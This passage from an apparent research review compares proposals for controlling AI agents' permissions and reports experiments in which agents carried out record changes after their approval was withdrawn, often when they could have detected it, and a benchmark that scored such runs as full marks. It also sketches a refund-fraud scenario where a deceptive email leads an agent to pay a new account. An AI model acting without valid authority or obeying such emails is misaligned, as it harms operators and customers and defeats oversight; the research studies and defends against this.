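Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their proposal on 17 simulated bank agents, using random vectors in place of real reasoning. When they made one agent fail, the software blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running, which follows directly from the blocking rule. The drift monitor flagged all seven agents whose vectors the researchers had altered and none of the rest, but the alterations were large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. Because the simulation used no language model, it can't show how often a new version makes a real agent unsafe or how long revalidation takes.

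Shajari wrote working code and connected it to an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In the 48 trading tests, the code followed its rules. For example, it ignored a change to a dashboard's color theme and rejected an outdated order before it reached the broker. Shajari designed both the system and the tests, has patents pending on related ideas, and did not compare the system with a rival. The tests supplied each change directly to the software, so they don't measure how often a monitor would miss one.

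Shajari's proposal is further along because other people can run the code. But neither study measured how much harm its proposal prevents or how much work is lost when it is used with a real agent, so the choice between the two still depends on argument.

### Approved changes that add up

Both proposals respond to a change when it happens. Campbell (2026), in *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, describes a danger that builds up over many properly approved changes. For example, an agent gets permission to create temporary storage, then to read a second source of data, then to pass work to a helper agent. Together, these permissions let it copy sensitive data into storage that outlives the task and give the helper access to that data. Nobody approved this combined result, and the new storage appears in no inventory.

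The same could happen to the refund agent. In April the retailer lets the agent update customers' bank details. In June it allows refunds to bank accounts as well as cards, and in August it lets the agent open claims for customers who write by email. Each change saves the clerks work. By September, someone can use a deceptive email to get the agent to open a claim, enter a new account number and send $200 to that account. Every hash still matches because the retailer updated the manifest each time.

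Campbell's test looks at the whole configuration. Let P be what the company's standing policy allows, cᵢ each approved change, and B the configuration that results from all of them. The danger arises when

grant(cᵢ) ⊆ P for every i, but reach(B) ⊄ P

Here grant(cᵢ) is the power that a change was supposed to add, and reach(B) is everything the parts can do in combination. The symbol ⊆ means "lies within", and ⊄ means "does not lie within". If the payment system blocks payments to an account whose details changed in the past week, the agent cannot immediately use the combination. Campbell counts the danger as real only if the agent can still use the forbidden power with such controls in place.

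Full suspension only partly solves this problem. Each revalidation tests the agent with all its changes so far, but the tests may not include a customer who tries the three steps in sequence. Because of the cap on tools, the refund agent's risk score would rise from 16.2 to at most 20, so the agent would stay in Tier 2 unless someone also raised its impact or autonomy rating. Discarding the baseline after each new model version also makes slow drift harder to see, unless the retailer keeps the March results and pass marks for comparison, as in the FDA's plans for medical devices.

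Shajari's ceiling is a firmer limit, since new evidence can never expand the agent's powers beyond what its owner has declared. But the retailer raised the ceiling in April, June and August. Shajari leaves to future work the problem of actions that are individually authorized but combine across several agents.

Either proposal could include Campbell's test whenever an operator adds a tool or permission. The test would need a written policy that forbids the dangerous combination, such as "the agent may not both choose and pay a new account". Campbell's paper contains worked scenarios but no experiment, and the software can only approximate everything a set of tools could do. For an agent with 20 tools, a person could at least check all 190 pairs, but the complete fraud in the refund example requires three powers.

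### When approval lapses in the middle of a task

An agent may be partway through a task when an operator suspends it or narrows its powers. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested what agents do in that situation in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. Five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record. The models' instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. After an agent had started a task, the software withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

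In some runs the agent got no signal. In others it received a notice, or had a tool with which it could check the status at any time. These are the runs in which it completed the task without valid authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
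| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Total | 132 of 166 (80%) | 26 of 167 (16%) | 99 of 171 (58%) |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests as possible security risks. Without a signal, the agents could not detect many of the changes, so the 80% does not measure carelessness. But in the 67 runs where an agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, it still made the unauthorized write 47 times.

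Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less because most agents seldom used it. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol checked its status in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Notices can come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had sent the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive.

Sometimes the model has no chance to react to a change, so even a perfectly obedient model could not stop an unauthorized action. LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action. It then carries out the action without checking whether anything has changed since the pause began. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the record during the pause, and all 28 waiting writes went through without authority.

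The remedy is for the service that stores the record to check the authority as part of the write. Checking the record just before the write still let through 9 of 12 unauthorized cases, partly because approval could lapse between the check and the write. When the service checked the full authority and wrote the change in one indivisible step, it stopped all 12 and still allowed the 12 legitimate writes. Santos-Grueiro's checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

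An agent can sometimes continue its task after being refused an action. In 12 runs of a programming trial, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish their code to the live system without being told. The service refused every attempt. In 11 of those runs, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test system that it had separate permission to use. This supports narrowing an agent's powers where a safe alternative exists, as long as something outside the agent enforces the limit.

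Ordinary tests can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro also used three retail tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer service agents, and withdrew permission just before the first change to an account. Four of the five models made the unauthorized change in every run, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it checked only the final database. The retailer's own tests should therefore record whether the agent still had authority at each payment.

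The experiments were small and used invented policies. A check at the write can enforce only the conditions that somebody has listed, and it protects only writes that pass through it. If the retailer approves a refund but a payment company sends the money, the retailer can issue a short-lived, single-use permit for that exact refund. In Santos-Grueiro's design, an issued permit stays usable until it expires, even if the retailer then suspends the agent, so it should last a few seconds at most.
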